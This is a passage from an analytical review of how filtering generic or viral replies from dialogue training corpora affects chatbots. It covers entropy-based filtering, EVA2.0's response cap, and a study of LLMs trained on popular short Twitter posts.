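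Part of the improvement may come from longer replies. When Roller and colleagues forced a version of BlenderBot to write at least 20 tokens per reply, evaluators preferred its conversations to those of the unconstrained version by 83% to 17%, although the training data were the same. However, Gu and colleagues found that a minimum length made EVA2.0 contradict itself more often.

Liu and colleagues' method would also let a viral slogan keep a lot of influence, because it adds the two scores. A slogan of average length with 20,000 copies has an E of 0 and an F of 1, so its weight is about 0.5 and its copies count as much as 10,000 unique replies. Multiplying the scores instead would bring the weight close to zero.

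### Removing replies that fit many messages

Csaky and colleagues delete generic responses instead of weighting them. They identify a generic response t by its entropy, which is high if it answers many different messages:

H(t) = − Σ p(s | t) log₂ p(s | t)

Here p(s | t) is the share of response t's occurrences that answer message s. If "I don't know" answers eight different messages once each, its entropy is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, but if it always answers the same message, its entropy is 0. The researchers also calculated the entropy of each message's replies, to find open-ended messages.

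On DailyDialog, they removed pairs with an entropy above 1 bit. This removed 7.0% of pairs when filtering by response, 5.6% by message and 12.2% with both filters. They then compared the models on 17 automatic measures, including reply length, vocabulary variety and similarity to the human reply.

Filtering by response worked best. When validation loss was lowest, the model trained on this data beat the unfiltered one on 16 of the 17 measures. Its replies averaged 10.9 words instead of 8.6, and BLEU-2, here on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.135 to 0.159. Filtering by message made replies slightly longer than no filtering did, but it lowered BLEU-2 from 0.135 to 0.133 and made the model's word choice less like that of the human replies.

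Neither filter is meant for replies that many people repeat under one post. The table shows what each would do at a threshold of 1 bit.

| Case | Filter | Entropy in bits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Me too", once under each of 10,000 posts | by response | 13.3 | all copies removed |
| A slogan with 20,000 copies under one post | by response | 0 | all copies kept |
| A post with 1,000 identical replies | by message | 0 | all replies kept |
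| A post with 400 "Congratulations" and 600 different replies | by message | 6.5 | all replies removed |
| A post with 1,000 different replies | by message | 10.0 | all replies removed |

Filtering by response keeps a viral slogan repeated under one post, because identical replies to a single post have low entropy. Filtering by message is even less suitable, because it deletes the posts with the most varied replies and keeps those with the most repetitive ones. Csaky and colleagues' results are therefore evidence about generic responses, not viral posts.

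Even for generic responses, the evidence that filtering helps is limited. Csaky and colleagues left human evaluation for future work, and their automatic scores on DailyDialog are doubtful. The unfiltered model's BLEU-2 rose from 0.135 to 0.333 after 150 passes over the data, long after its validation loss had started to worsen. Csaky and colleagues suspected that the training and test sets shared many messages, and Wen and colleagues' count of identical pairs supports this.

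The researchers also tested their method on 220,000 examples from Twitter, which are closer to the corpora behind most social media chatbots. Filtering by response removed 1.8% of the pairs. The model's average reply grew from 20.6 words to 29.0, further from the human average of 14.0, and its replies contained a smaller share of distinct word pairs. BLEU-2 rose from 0.067 to 0.074, but this doesn't show that the model improved, because human replies picked at random from the training data scored 0.075.

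Csaky and colleagues also tried grouping similar messages before calculating entropy, so that greetings with different names would count as the same message. This worked less well than comparing exact texts. They blame grouping errors, which put more than 5,000 unrelated messages into one group.

*Filtering Noisy Dialogue Corpora by Connectivity and Content Relatedness* (2020) used human raters to judge replies to 100 test messages. In one example, three of four comparison models answered "Because we want to keep him safe" with "I don't know what you're talking about", while the paper's model replied "We need to get him out of here." But the paper's filter selects pairs by how well the response relates to the context, so the evaluation does not test the effect of removing copies.

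### EVA2.0 against its predecessor

EVA2.0 is the only one of these chatbots whose developers used a cap of 1,000 responses. Gu and colleagues compared it with the first EVA, which also has 2.8 billion parameters. Their main automatic measure was F1, which combines the share of words in the model's reply that appear in the human reply with the share of words in the human reply that appear in the model's.

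| | First EVA | EVA2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 181 GB | 60 GB |
| Conversations in the data | 1.4 billion | 0.4 billion |
| F1, replies to a single message | 13.1 | 17.0 |
| F1, replies in longer conversations | 15.3 | 17.8 |
| Share of replies that make sense | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Share of replies specific to the context | 0.60 | 0.70 |

EVA2.0 did better on every measure with a third of the data. The F1 scores come from 10,000 conversations each, but the human ratings come from a test set of only 50 items. A rise from 0.68 to 0.76 is a difference of four items, which could easily be chance. The difference was larger when each model talked to itself for nine turns and annotators rated the whole conversation. In that test, the average score for making sense rose from 1.21 to 1.71.

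However, the cap was only one of many changes:

- **Filtering:** Gu and colleagues removed conversations with low scores for relevance and fluency, along with whole datasets of customer-service dialogue.
- **Sources:** They added film subtitles, dialogue from novels, pairs from a question-and-answer site, and conversations written by crowd workers.
- **Architecture:** They changed how the model scales its attention scores.
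- **Decoding:** The first EVA used sampling. EVA2.0 combines sampling with beam search, a preference for longer replies and a ban on repeated phrases.

The change in decoding could explain the whole improvement in F1. When EVA2.0 used sampling alone, its F1 for single messages was 12.2, below the first EVA's 13.1. Annotators found that 60% of its replies made sense, compared with 68% for the first EVA. This comparison is not quite fair to EVA2.0, because the two models may have used different sampling settings. With sampling alone, 92% of the four-token sequences in EVA2.0's replies were distinct, compared with 51% for the first EVA. That suggests EVA2.0's sampling was more random, which usually lowers F1.

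Gu and colleagues credit the cleaner data, and note that even a 300-million-parameter version of EVA2.0 had an F1 of 16.2. That is good evidence that size was not decisive, but the small version differed from the first EVA in more than its data.

Their measurements of the corpus do not isolate the cap's effect either. The average relevance score rose from 55.2 to 93.8, but a rise was expected because they had used relevance to choose which conversations to keep. The share of conversations about Chinese stars fell only from 7.0% to 6.2%. If the cap had mainly removed fans' replies to celebrities, one might expect a larger drop, although the new sources also affect this figure. The paper does not report how many responses the cap removed, and the number may have been very small.

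Gu and colleagues did not compare two models that differed only in whether the cap was used, although they tested other choices this way. With the 300-million-parameter version, they compared arrangements of the model's layers and tried adding labels for the two speakers. The labels lowered F1 from 16.2 to 13.3, a difference almost as large as that between the first EVA and EVA2.0. A single design choice can therefore matter almost as much as all the changes between the two models combined, so the cap could account for anything from none to most of the improvement.

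### Training on popular short posts

In a more recent experiment, *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) gave four existing language models further training on Twitter posts. One set contained short, popular posts, with fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total. The control set contained posts of more than 100 tokens with at most 500 such reactions. Each set had 1.22 million tokens, and the models made three passes over it. All the models then received the same brief training in following instructions.

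The popular short posts did more harm. After training on these posts, Llama 3 8B, the most sensitive of the four models, answered 57.2% of a set of school science questions correctly. The paper reports the control's score as 74.9% in its main results and 72.1% in later tables. On RULER, a test of finding and combining information in long texts, Llama scored 71.0, compared with about 90 for the control. The other models lost less. Qwen3 4B, for example, answered 86.4% of the science questions correctly, compared with 90.3% for its control.

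To separate popularity from length, Xing and colleagues repeated the experiment with sets chosen to differ in only one of the two. They could do this because popularity and length were only weakly related in their data.

| Training data for Llama 3 8B | Science questions | RULER |
|---|---|---|
| No further training on posts | 77.2 | 93.9 |
| Long posts | 75.2 | 90.1 |
| Short posts | 65.2 | 73.2 |
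| Posts with no reactions | 70.7 | 83.9 |
| Posts with more than 500 reactions | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Randomly chosen posts | 66.8 | 76.4 |
| Web pages | 66.6 | 90.3 |

Popularity mattered more than length for the science questions, but less for RULER. Ordinary web pages lowered the score on the science questions as much as random posts did, so some of the damage came from further training itself. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth of its usual value, which makes each update to the model smaller, shrank the gap on RULER between popular short posts and their control from 19 points to 4.

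The study does not separate popularity from repetition, because the researchers never varied the number of copies. Exact copies made up 5.1% of the popular short posts and 14.1% of the control posts, and near-duplicates made up 5.7% and 20.6%. Because the popular short posts contained fewer duplicates, repetition cannot explain why they did more harm. The researchers did not report duplicate counts for the sets that differed only in popularity.

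Tone may be another reason. The popular short posts were angrier and more negative than the control posts, and their authors referred to themselves more often. If these qualities are harmful, a cap on viral threads could help a chatbot even when no two replies are alike. However, Xing and colleagues did not test conversation. They also selected posts by the number of reactions without collecting the replies, so a post with 50,000 identical replies could enter their data as a single text.
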